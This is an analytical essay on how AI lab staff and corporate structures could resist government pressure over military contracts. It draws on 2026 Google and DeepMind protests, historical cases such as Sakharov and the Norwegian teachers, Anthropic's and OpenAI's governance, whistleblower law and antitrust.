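At least four Google employees have said publicly that they left over the Pentagon contract or the company's military work in general. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for the Android operating system, told colleagues in May that management had lost its moral compass, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). He held a tenured university post in Austria, so, like the Italian professors who were close to their pensions, he had less to lose by refusing than most.

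Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to stop the contract before he left. He thought Google could ignore the resignations of a hundred ordinary engineers, but couldn't ignore losing a few people it could not replace. So he focused on Jeff Dean, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, and collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean. Hassabis passed Turner's proposal to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. Turner resigned without another job lined up.

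Turner believes Dean could have prevented the deal by threatening to leave. That is possible, but nobody outside Google knows what Dean said to Pichai. Dean did leave in August, with three colleagues, to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He gave scientific freedom as a reason, and no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon.

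Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch said that Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI safely in classified settings. Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began using sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the contract became public. She also objected to Google's work for Israel's armed forces.

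Liguori broke her contract by speaking, because it barred her from disparaging the company for the rest of her life. In a BBC interview relayed by 王 (2026) in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"), she said that colleagues feared reprisals and felt watched. Google answered that it has safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. The company is now considering changing the lifelong clause in existing contracts, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. If it does, her resignation will have made it easier for others to speak, though it did not affect the military contract.

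Several leading researchers, including a co-leader of the Gemini project, moved to rival laboratories in 2026. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) lists them separately from the people who resigned in protest. Google was falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, which is reason enough for an ambitious researcher to move. Company sources told Axios that low morale had helped delay a new model by months, but they did not say how much the Pentagon deal had contributed to it.

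### The union drive in London

DeepMind's London staff are seeking a union agreement that would give them a contractual right to refuse projects, such as technology for automated killing, on ethical grounds. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes over union recognition, to order a ballot. About 1,000 people would be eligible for membership. Steinhorn gives 1,200 and treats a vote as certain, but the committee must first find that the unions have enough support.

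Google says it respects employees' right to decide and has acted in good faith. A union official said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". The company also argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays, not over which contracts staff work on. If that argument succeeds, the staff could win the ballot and still have no right to refuse military work.

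The organisers are more optimistic about their bargaining power than the people who spoke to Nolan. The organisers say DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years and worries about losing researchers who are hard to replace. Both accounts may be right, since a company can cut ordinary engineering jobs while competing fiercely for a few hundred specialists. But the specialists have not yet tested their power with a strike, and some expect AI to make them easier to replace.

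### How the responses compare

Most of the protests were a form of open refusal, though often a weak one. People who signed a letter asked their employer to refuse, and nearly all of them kept working.

| Act | Response | People | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven petition, 2018 | Open refusal | About 4,000 | About 5% of Alphabet |
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | Open refusal, of a board | More than 700 | Over 90% of OpenAI |
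| "We Will Not Be Divided", 28 February 2026 | Open refusal | 573 at Google, 93 at OpenAI | About 0.3% and at least 0.9% |
| Court brief, March 2026 | Open refusal | More than 30 | Below 0.1% of the two companies |
| Letter to Pichai, by May 2026 | Open refusal | About 1,000 | About 0.5% of Alphabet |
| Google resignations, May to October 2026 | Open refusal | At least 4 | Below 0.01% of Alphabet |

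The companies also responded differently. Anthropic openly refused. OpenAI came closer to accommodation, agreeing to serve the Pentagon while asking for limits, and Google came closer to compliance. By autumn Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and a start-up called Reflection had also signed agreements, so the Pentagon had many suppliers to choose from.

The largest letter of the year, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for the US government's support on the pace of AI development rather than refusing to do something. It was signed by 1,324 employees of leading AI companies in July. Willison notes that the signers included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Employees risk much less by signing a letter when their own bosses have signed it.

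Outsiders would not see quiet sabotage, so its absence from the table is not evidence about whether it happened. Moving to a rival laboratory in the same country does not count as emigration. The June export order gave Anthropic's foreign employees a reason to consider leaving the United States, but it lasted only eighteen days, too short for most people to find a job abroad and move.

Researchers in China would take a greater risk by protesting. If they need official approval to travel, they could lose it, as well as their jobs, for complaining. Their public silence would therefore be even weaker evidence of agreement than the silence of most Google employees.

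## Which institutional protections helped, and what AI laboratories have in their place

In 1933 German professors had at least as much legal job security as British professors. The British professors kept their posts because nobody in power wanted to remove them. A protection that existed only under a mild government may have achieved nothing, so the useful evidence comes from cases in which a rule or an institution obstructed something a government wanted.

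### Protected employment

German professors were civil servants with posts for life, and before 1933 a ministry could normally dismiss one only after disciplinary proceedings. In March 1933 Hitler's cabinet gained the power to pass laws without parliament, and its civil service law ended that security in April. Because the state grants this kind of tenure and can revoke it, it protects professors least when the state itself wants to dismiss them.

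Job security can also fail without any change in the law, because nearly every secure post allows dismissal for misconduct. The AAUP describes how Russian administrators have fired opponents of the war for breaking a university ethics code, for example by using inappropriate language in public.

Money that people had already earned was safer. The older Italians who refused the 1931 oath lost their chairs but kept their pensions.

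AI researchers have less job security than the professors had. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason. A laboratory under pressure from an official could dismiss a critic without explaining why. British staff, including DeepMind's in London, can challenge an unfair dismissal once they have worked long enough, but those who win usually receive compensation rather than their jobs back.

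### Self-government: Sakharov and the Soviet Academy

The Soviet Academy of Sciences never expelled Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who became the country's best-known dissident. It had elected him a full member in 1953. The Academy's charter required a two-thirds vote to expel a member, and members voted by secret ballot on both elections and expulsions.

Academy members voted more freely in secret than they spoke in public. In June 1964 they were expected to admit Nikolai Nuzhdin, an ally of Lysenko, but Sakharov and others spoke against him, and the members rejected him by a large majority. Khrushchev was furious and threatened to dissolve the Academy, but he fell from power that October. In August 1973, forty academicians signed a public letter condemning Sakharov. Some probably meant it, but the leadership could not be sure how even those forty would vote in secret,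 let alone two-thirds of the members.

The Academy could not protect Sakharov from the police. On 22 January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, police stopped the Academy car that was taking him to work. KGB officers got in and ordered the driver to go to the prosecutor's office, where an official read out a decree, according to *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (1980), in the underground human rights journal A Chronicle of Current Events. The authorities banished Sakharov to Gorky without a trial and kept him there for almost seven years. When he went on hunger strike, they force-fed him. But he remained an academician and received the monthly payment that came with the title. He also stayed on the staff of the Lebedev Institute in Moscow, and the authorities let its physicists visit him.

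Soviet physicists liked to tell a story about a meeting at which officials wondered whether any academy had ever expelled a member like Sakharov. Kapitza supposedly replied that the Prussian Academy had expelled Einstein in 1933. (Einstein had in fact resigned first.) The story suggests that the leadership was also cautious because foreign scientists would have made the same comparison. The secret ballot probably helped Sakharov, but we cannot separate its effect from that of the fear of embarrassment abroad.

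The Academy had not resisted Stalin in this way. In 1936 it expelled two chemists, Vladimir Ipatieff and Alexei Chichibabin, for refusing to return from abroad. High office did not protect people's families either. Kojevnikov points out that even members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had convicts among their closest relatives. A secret ballot helps only if voters do not fear for their lives and the ruler accepts the result.

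Scientists' votes for Sakharov in 1989 are weaker evidence, because Gorbachev had already let him come home. Sakharov had recently joined the Academy's governing presidium (Physics Today, *Sakharov Elected to Presidium of Soviet Academy of Sciences*, 1989), but in January the Academy's leaders left him off their list of candidates for the new Soviet parliament. Two days later the Lebedev Institute's physicists backed him by 1,543 votes to 22 in a secret ballot (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Physicists Support Sakharov's Parliament Bid*). On 2 February more than 1,000 scientists demonstrated in the Academy's courtyard. Physics Today (1989) calls the demonstration unprecedented and reports that Sakharov then gave up easier routes into parliament because he wanted to represent only the Academy. He won one of its seats in April.

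Secret voting protects members who act out of prejudice as well as those who act out of courage. In 1992 members of the Academy's Russian successor voted down all four candidates its nuclear physics section had proposed. Three were Jews, and the fourth was the minister of atomic energy. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Science Group Excludes Jews, Minorities* reports that Vitaly Goldansky, a senior member, saw antisemitism in the results.

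### How Hungary took its academy's institutes

In 2019 Hungary's government weakened the Hungarian Academy of Sciences by taking away its research institutes, but left its name, members and elections alone. The institutes were the country's main research network, with about 5,000 staff. Early that year the innovation ministry withheld part of their funding, and in July parliament passed a law that moved them to a new organisation from September. The prime minister appointed the new organisation's governing board, and the ministry nominated as many of the board's ordinary members as the Academy did. Most academicians opposed the law and thousands of people marched against it in Budapest, but the government had a large majority in parliament.

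Russia had done much the same a few years earlier. According to T-invariant, a reform launched after Putin returned to the presidency in 2012 eventually took away the Russian Academy's independence and its control over its institutes. The state also replaced elected university rectors with appointed ones, and most of the rectors who signed the 2022 statement supporting the war were appointees. After the 2020 protests in Belarus, the government gave universities vice-rectors for security who came from the security services.

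The Soviet Academy's ballot protected a person's membership. The Hungarian academicians could still vote, but they no longer controlled the laboratories or the salaries. The equivalent for an AI laboratory would be losing control of its computers and model weights to the government. Its board could stay formally independent but would have little left to decide.

Most AI researchers have no vote on who runs their laboratory. Laboratories usually rely instead on ethics reviews and internal safety committees, which generally report to the executives whose projects they examine.

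### Independent money

Private money has helped individual refusers more than it has helped institutions. The Norwegian teachers' fund kept families fed while the men were in the Arctic, and the teachers kept refusing. The Rockefeller Foundation had largely paid for the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, but the German army took the institute over soon after the war began. The institute's director, Peter Debye, left for the United States because the authorities told him to become a German citizen or give up the post.

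The Central European University in Budapest had a large endowment from the financier George Soros. In 2017 Hungary's parliament changed the rules for foreign universities so that the university could no longer enrol students there for its American degrees. The university used its own money to move most of its teaching to Vienna, but that money could not keep it in Budapest.

AI companies are far richer than any academy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. With that much cash, the company could survive the loss of its government business for a long time. But Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it could not afford to lose many private customers as well.

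Employees are becoming independent too. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in what Scripps News called the largest public offering ever (*Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Staff could sell a tenth of their shares that day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026). Someone who has sold enough to live on has much less to lose by refusing an order. But the rest of their wealth still depends on the share price, which a hostile government announcement could lower within hours.

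Money helps only if the employer cannot take it back. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after journalists revealed it.

### Professional associations

The Norwegian teachers and Dutch doctors succeeded largely because they had underground networks that reached almost everyone in their professions. Their official organisations were less useful because the occupiers were trying to take them over. The German Physical Society kept its Jewish members longer than similar bodies did, but removed them when the ministry insisted.

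An association can also survive by not challenging the state. The Russian Political Science Association still holds its annual meetings, as the AAUP notes, although its members cannot openly discuss the war.

In 2015 the American Psychological Association barred its members from taking part in national security interrogations, after an inquiry found that its officials had worked with the Pentagon to keep its earlier ethics rules loose. The military then withdrew psychologists from much of their work with detainees at Guantánamo Bay. Psychologists had reason to obey the ban because they need a state licence to practise and risk losing it if they break their profession's ethical rules. But the association acted years after the worst abuses, when the government had already renounced them.

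Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so an engineer who ignores computing societies' codes of ethics can carry on working, and AI researchers could not copy the Dutch doctors by handing in their licences together. Their closest substitute is a trade union, such as the one DeepMind's London staff are trying to get recognised. Even if the union won staff the right to refuse projects, it could not force the company to turn down a contract, and a government could still call a strike a threat to national security.

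### Courts

Courts are the protection most clearly designed for use against a government, and they have sometimes worked. They reinstated most of the Californian professors who had refused the oath, weakened the American rules on encryption, and overturned the convictions of Turkey's Academics for Peace. In each case officials had tried to punish or restrict people, so mild rulers alone do not explain these outcomes. But the governments did obey the rulings, and courts have no means of their own to force a government to comply.

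Where judges do not stand up to the government, going to court can make things worse. Yulia Galyamina, who taught at the Russian presidential academy, lost her job after the justice ministry declared her a "foreign agent". She sued and lost on appeal, and AAUP writes that other academics learned from the case how well the law worked for pushing people out. The sociologist Boris Kagarlitsky, who had criticised the war, first received only a fine. Prosecutors appealed, and in February 2024 a military court sentenced him to five years in prison.

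Courts are also slow. The European Union's highest court ruled in October 2020 that Hungary's treatment of the Central European University had been illegal, but the university had already moved.

American AI laboratories can sue the government, as Anthropic did; it has won once and lost once so far. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so a researcher in China whose employer or local police hold their passport has no comparable court to turn to.

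### Many possible employers

Other employers have protected more individual scientists than any legal guarantee has. Franck had an offer from Baltimore within two months, and Kantorowicz went from Berkeley to Princeton. In the Soviet Union the state was practically the only employer, so after 1946 Kapitza could work in a laboratory at his country house or have no laboratory. American physicists in the 1950s nominally had many possible employers, but those who needed a security clearance in effect had only the federal government.

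The option to work elsewhere protects people even when officials are hostile, provided those officials do not control every employer. But it protects the person who leaves and does little to stop the project. It may even help the project by removing people who object to it.

AI researchers can usually find work at a rival laboratory, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements. But most of the leading American companies have now accepted the Pentagon's terms, so someone who leaves one of them over military work may find that the next employer has the same contract. Foreign staff have fewer options. A worker on an H-1B, the usual American visa for specialists, normally has sixty days after a job ends to find a new employer or leave the country.

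### Yandex and VKontakte

Two Russian internet companies show what can happen to special shares and founders' votes when the state wants control.

Yandex, Russia's leading search company, had a Dutch parent, a listing in New York and a founder, Arkady Volozh, whose shares carried extra votes. In 2009 it gave the state bank Sberbank a "golden share", which let the bank veto the sale of a large stake. In 2019 a member of parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20 per cent. Yandex's share price fell sharply, and in November the company offered a compromise. A new Public Interest Foundation, with a board drawn from universities, business groups and Yandex's managers, took over the golden share. The foundation could block anyone from acquiring 10 per cent or more, veto the transfer of important technology or Russians' personal data, and nominate two directors.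 The politician withdrew the bill.

These arrangements reassured the state that foreigners would not take control of Yandex, but did nothing to stop the state from influencing the company in other ways. A law in force since 2017 made large news services liable for false reports unless the reports came from registered media. As a result, when Russia invaded Ukraine, Yandex's home page showed its millions of visitors mostly the official version of the war.

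After the invasion, trading in Yandex's shares stopped in New York, the European Union imposed sanctions on Volozh, and thousands of employees left Russia. In 2022 Yandex sold its news service to VK, a company controlled by state-linked businesses. In 2024 the Dutch parent sold the rest of its Russian business, which was most of the company, for about $5 billion. The buyers were a group of managers and investors that included a fund linked to the oil company Lukoil. Russian rules required foreign owners to sell at no more than half the market value. The foundation's veto did not help the owners, who were selling because the war had left them little choice.

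VK itself began as an independent company, the social network VKontakte, which Pavel Durov founded in 2006. By 2012 he owned only about 12 per cent of it, but Mail.ru, another shareholder, let him vote its 40 per cent. In December 2011, during protests over a rigged election, the FSB security service asked him to close opposition groups on the network. He refused and kept his job.

In April 2013 two of Durov's co-founders sold their 48 per cent to an investment fund whose head had sat on the boards of state energy companies. That December, according to Durov, the FSB demanded personal data about the organisers of Ukrainian protest groups, and he refused again. He sold his own shares in January 2014. The company dismissed him that April, and he left Russia. Mail.ru, which belonged largely to the billionaire Alisher Usmanov, owned the whole network by September.

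No published document shows that the Kremlin arranged the 2013 sale, and Durov was also in a bitter business dispute with the new shareholders. But his control depended on other people's votes and on investors who were free to sell. His two refusals protected some users for a few years, until new managers took over VKontakte.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has tried to prevent anyone from buying control of it in this way. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five kinds of share.

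| Share | Main holders | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and the co-founders | One vote each, but never more than 49.9% together while the Class F share exists |
| Class F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
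| Class N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the body's purpose is to keep the company's management in line with its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Like the members of an academy, the trustees elect their own successors, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

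The founders' single Class F share carries no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups elected in different years, so a buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace most of it. Most large American companies have abandoned this defence against takeovers. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that even if an outsider got hold of the trust's share, the directors would still have to respect the company's public purpose.

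Critics doubt how independent the trust is. Before the filing, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Mowshowitz reads the new rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. Popular AI points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) that the trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management. Under the rules before the share sale, Anthropic at least had to tell the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gave the trust's directors a chance to object.

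If the government applied the pressure, this structure would mainly protect Anthropic's leaders from investors. Shareholders losing money because Anthropic had refused a contract could not vote its leaders out, as they might at an ordinary company. But in 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department used procurement and export powers against Anthropic, and no class of share protects against those. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation requires its directors to weigh its mission against profit. This lets them accept losses but does not let them disobey a lawful order.

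The structure also means that officials would have to put pressure on only a few people. An official who wanted the founders' share would need to persuade, frighten or remove only a few of its seven owners, and three of the five trustees make a majority. The trustees include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the government. Such people may be good at standing up to officials because they know how Washington works, but they may also be more likely to accept the government's view of what security requires.

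### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI also has a body above its shareholders. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation and renamed its non-profit parent the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but it can appoint and remove all the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model it considers too dangerous.

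Nearly all the directors of OpenAI's foundation also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so the two boards are unlikely to disagree. In 2023 a more independent board dismissed Sam Altman, but it reinstated him within days under pressure from Microsoft and from staff who threatened to leave. The legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board less power than it appears to when others can make that threat.

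The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated some of the terms and can enforce them. They are independent of the federal government, so they could object if it pushed OpenAI to abandon its charitable purpose. They could also pressure the company themselves. The foundation would have to decide for itself whether a military contract fitted its purpose, and it did not stop the Pentagon agreement.

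### Whistleblower laws

Whistleblower laws protect employees who report wrongdoing or danger. The new ones for AI mainly cover reports to the authorities about a company, so they help less when an employee's complaint is about the authorities themselves.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that it has broken the Act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a "catastrophic risk". Large developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a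 single incident. The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a researcher who believed that a lawful military use of a model would end in disaster could not rely on it.

California's older labour law helps more in one respect, because it also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. It covers engineers outside the safety team too.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators removed the whistleblower section of an early draft, but this left a smaller gap than it seems to. New York's general labour law already protects workers who report, or refuse to join in, conduct that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. This protection is not limited to safety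 staff.

Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. They can report anonymously to the EU's AI Office through a channel it set up in late 2025. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the areas where a government is most likely to make demands.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025, with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI dangers or violations to federal officials, to Congress or within the company. It would also stop employers from using contracts to make workers waive those rights.

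If the pressure came from the White House, reporting to Congress or a state attorney general could still be useful, but reporting to a federal agency might only inform the people responsible. Staff with access to classified information have even fewer choices, since telling a journalist could be a crime. They can go to the congressional intelligence committees or to an inspector general, an internal watchdog in a government department. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in one night.

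None of these laws protects someone who refuses lawful work they consider wrong, and most of the Google and OpenAI protesters were objecting to work of that kind.

### Antitrust law and joint refusal

The Norwegian teachers won by refusing together, and Alex Turner wished the AI laboratories had done the same. American companies that refuse together may break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing on how they will do business.

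On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their main evidence is that Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down together, and that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. They also cite the July statement, in which senior laboratory employees admitted to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

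According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask the government for regulation. They object to private agreements, which they say replace "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to arrange talks between laboratories, or at least permit them.

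The suit is about the pace of development and does not mention military contracts. But a pact to reject the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause would be an easier target, because it would be an open agreement among suppliers about what they will sell to a customer. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. The laboratories could reply that they want limits on surveillance, not higher prices, and could cite a 1982 decision in which the court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants. But those boycotters were customers, not competing companies. Nobody can be sure how a court would treat the laboratories.

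That uncertainty may be enough to deter them, since companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused. The Justice Department can also bring antitrust cases itself, so a government that disliked a joint refusal could respond with a lawsuit. Asking for government permission solves the legal problem when companies want to slow down, but not when they want to refuse the government.

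A laboratory can still refuse alone and in public, as Anthropic did, and hope that its rivals separately decide to do the same. Employees of different companies can sign the same letter with less risk, though the plaintiffs' use of the July statement may make some company lawyers nervous about that too.

### The protections compared

In the table, "changed the outcome" means that a protection held, at least partly, against a government that wanted something else.

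| Protection | Historical result | AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected employment | Failed in Germany in 1933; pensions made refusal easier in Italy | At-will jobs in the United States; some dismissal rights in Britain | The state can change the law, and employers can find a pretext |
| Self-governing bodies | Probably changed the outcome for Sakharov's membership; failed under Stalin and in Hungary | Anthropic's trust and employee share | The state can take the laboratories and leave the votes |
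| Independent money | Changed the outcome for Norway's teachers; did not keep a university in Budapest | Company cash and employees' shares | The state can damage the business or the share price |
| Professional associations | Changed the outcome where nearly the whole profession joined; official bodies often gave way | Union drive at DeepMind | AI researchers have no licence to withhold |
| Courts | Changed the outcome in California and Turkey; failed in Russia | Lawsuits such as Anthropic's | Slow, and dependent on a government that obeys |
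| Many employers | Protected individuals in the West; largely absent in the Soviet Union | Rival laboratories | The project continues without the people who leave |
| Ownership structures | Failed at Yandex and VKontakte | Anthropic's founders' share; OpenAI's foundation | They restrain investors, not governments |
| Whistleblower law | Little or no test in the cases here | Laws in California, New York and the European Union; a bill in Congress | Little help against lawful government demands |
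| Joint refusal | Changed the outcome in Norway and the Netherlands | Public refusals by separate companies; staff letters | Antitrust law may forbid an agreement between companies |

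## What the history predicts for AI laboratories, and where the comparison breaks

An obvious objection to comparing American AI laboratories with German universities or Soviet institutes is that the American government is elected. Voters can remove a president, but they have no such control over Google's engineers or Anthropic's founders, whom they never elected. If a few hundred highly paid specialists can decide what the armed forces may use, they have considerable power and answer for it to nobody outside their company. OpenAI's staff showed such power in 2023, when they overturned the board's lawful decision to dismiss the chief executive.

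Much of this is right. Most of the German scholars lost their posts because of their ancestry, and American AI staff have faced nothing like that. A government that declines to buy a product because it dislikes the terms is not coercing anyone.

But whether the law still limits officials matters more here than whether they won an election. Courts must be able to overrule them, and people who refuse a demand must be able to leave and speak without further punishment. By this test, the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is mixed. Judge Lin found that officials had punished the company for its speech, which is coercion, but the officials defended themselves in court and won on one of the two designations.

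The test needs one refinement, because a legal limit protects people only if the government cannot remove it alone. Hitler's cabinet, for example, dismissed the professors under a law it had written itself.

The test also helps to judge the staff's own conduct. Employees have the best case when they refuse to help break the law and a weaker one when they object to a lawful policy, as most of the Google protesters did. Secret sabotage is hard to justify while courts and elections work, because it takes the decision away from others, while open refusal and resignation leave it with them.

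### Where AI researchers are strong and weak

AI researchers have some advantages that few scientists in the historical cases had. jhallard, who did technical work at a leading laboratory for a few years, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a surprising fraction of the core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. By contrast, Giuseppe Levi signed the Italian oath partly because his family needed his salary. Rival companies would also hire most of these AI researchers, and several other countries have AI industries. China's has become more attractive because its companies and universities have quickly caught up in advanced research, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). But anyone who moved there might find it hard to leave.

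AI researchers' weaknesses are mostly new. A mathematician could leave Göttingen in 1933 with nearly everything the work required. Someone who trains leading AI models needs an enormous data centre and cannot take it abroad, so an emigrant has to find another company or government that owns one. Companies also usually hand over shares in instalments over several years, and people who resign lose the shares they have not yet received.

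Employees of AI laboratories would also find it harder to hide sabotage. Fleck and his fellow prisoners deceived an SS doctor who knew less about typhus than they did. These laboratories can log their employees' code, messages and experiments, and managers can use AI models to review them all.

Many researchers also depend on visas. No laboratory seems to publish the share of its staff who are foreign, so the available figures are indirect. Lawfare reports that about 70 per cent of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad. All eleven researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). IFP, a think tank, found that 25 of the 42 American companies on a Forbes list of leading AI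 start-ups had an immigrant founder (*Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI*, 2025).

These figures count people by birthplace, and many of them have since become citizens. Visa applications are a better guide to who is vulnerable. Anthropic had 59 certified applications for H-1B visas in the second quarter of 2026, up from 10 a year earlier, and OpenAI had 63, up from 20 (Business Today, 2026). These numbers are small, but each covers only three months and one type of visa.

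Officials could use visas to pressure a laboratory without ordering it to do anything. jhallard suggests they might speed up renewals for companies that cooperate and tighten eligibility for the others. A court would struggle to tell a punitive delay from an ordinary one. The restrictions on Anthropic's models also worried people at other companies, according to The Information's headline, *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*.

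### Knowledge that a state cannot seize

Staff will keep their power only if they know things that nobody has written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They thought the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb if its designers retired or died without training successors.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said that even the best left out major pieces of physics, so they needed experience to judge which results to trust. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained, and one designer estimated that the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried and failed to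 write a secret textbook on the subject.

The history of the bomb provided more evidence. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and a few younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the design, but Los Alamos ended up with a technical staff of about 3,000. Even with Fuchs's description of the American bomb, the Soviets took slightly longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to make it. Livermore's staff could read Los Alamos's documents, but their first two tests failed in 1953, and the first explosion was too weak to bring down the test tower.

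Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Soviets also had to build a plutonium industry in a ruined country, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of design. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, although most of those countries had little contact with experienced designers. The American designers also had a motive to stress the importance of experience, because some of them were resisting a ban on nuclear testing. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, accept that people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly. A lack of tacit knowledge therefore seems to delay a newcomer by years, but not to stop a determined state.

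jhallard applies the idea to AI. No laboratory has a fixed recipe for a better model, and researchers often cannot say why one training run succeeds and another disappoints. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up when jhallard wrote the essay in 2026. This suggests that some of the knowledge belongs to teams, so a government could not acquire it by hiring or conscripting a few famous people.

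The essay then describes a hypothetical in which the government forces Anthropic to retrain a model. Employees stop working late and write defensive memos, and the retraining takes twice as long as it should. Three or four important people leave within a month or so. Investors become nervous, customers gradually leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

jhallard calls this a thought experiment, and the historical record supports only part of it. The Soviet rocket bureau that collapsed in 1939 fits it well. But Petlyakov's team designed an excellent bomber in prison, so some people do good work even for a state that has locked them up. The slowdown that jhallard describes would also be hard to detect, since research is often late for ordinary reasons.

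### When AI does the research

Staff would lose this power if AI could do their work. jhallard contrasts a laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee automated research. The government could manage the second much as it manages a defence contractor, by putting pressure on the executives. A patient government might wait for laboratories to automate their research.

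The best evidence on how close it is comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

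Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon do so.

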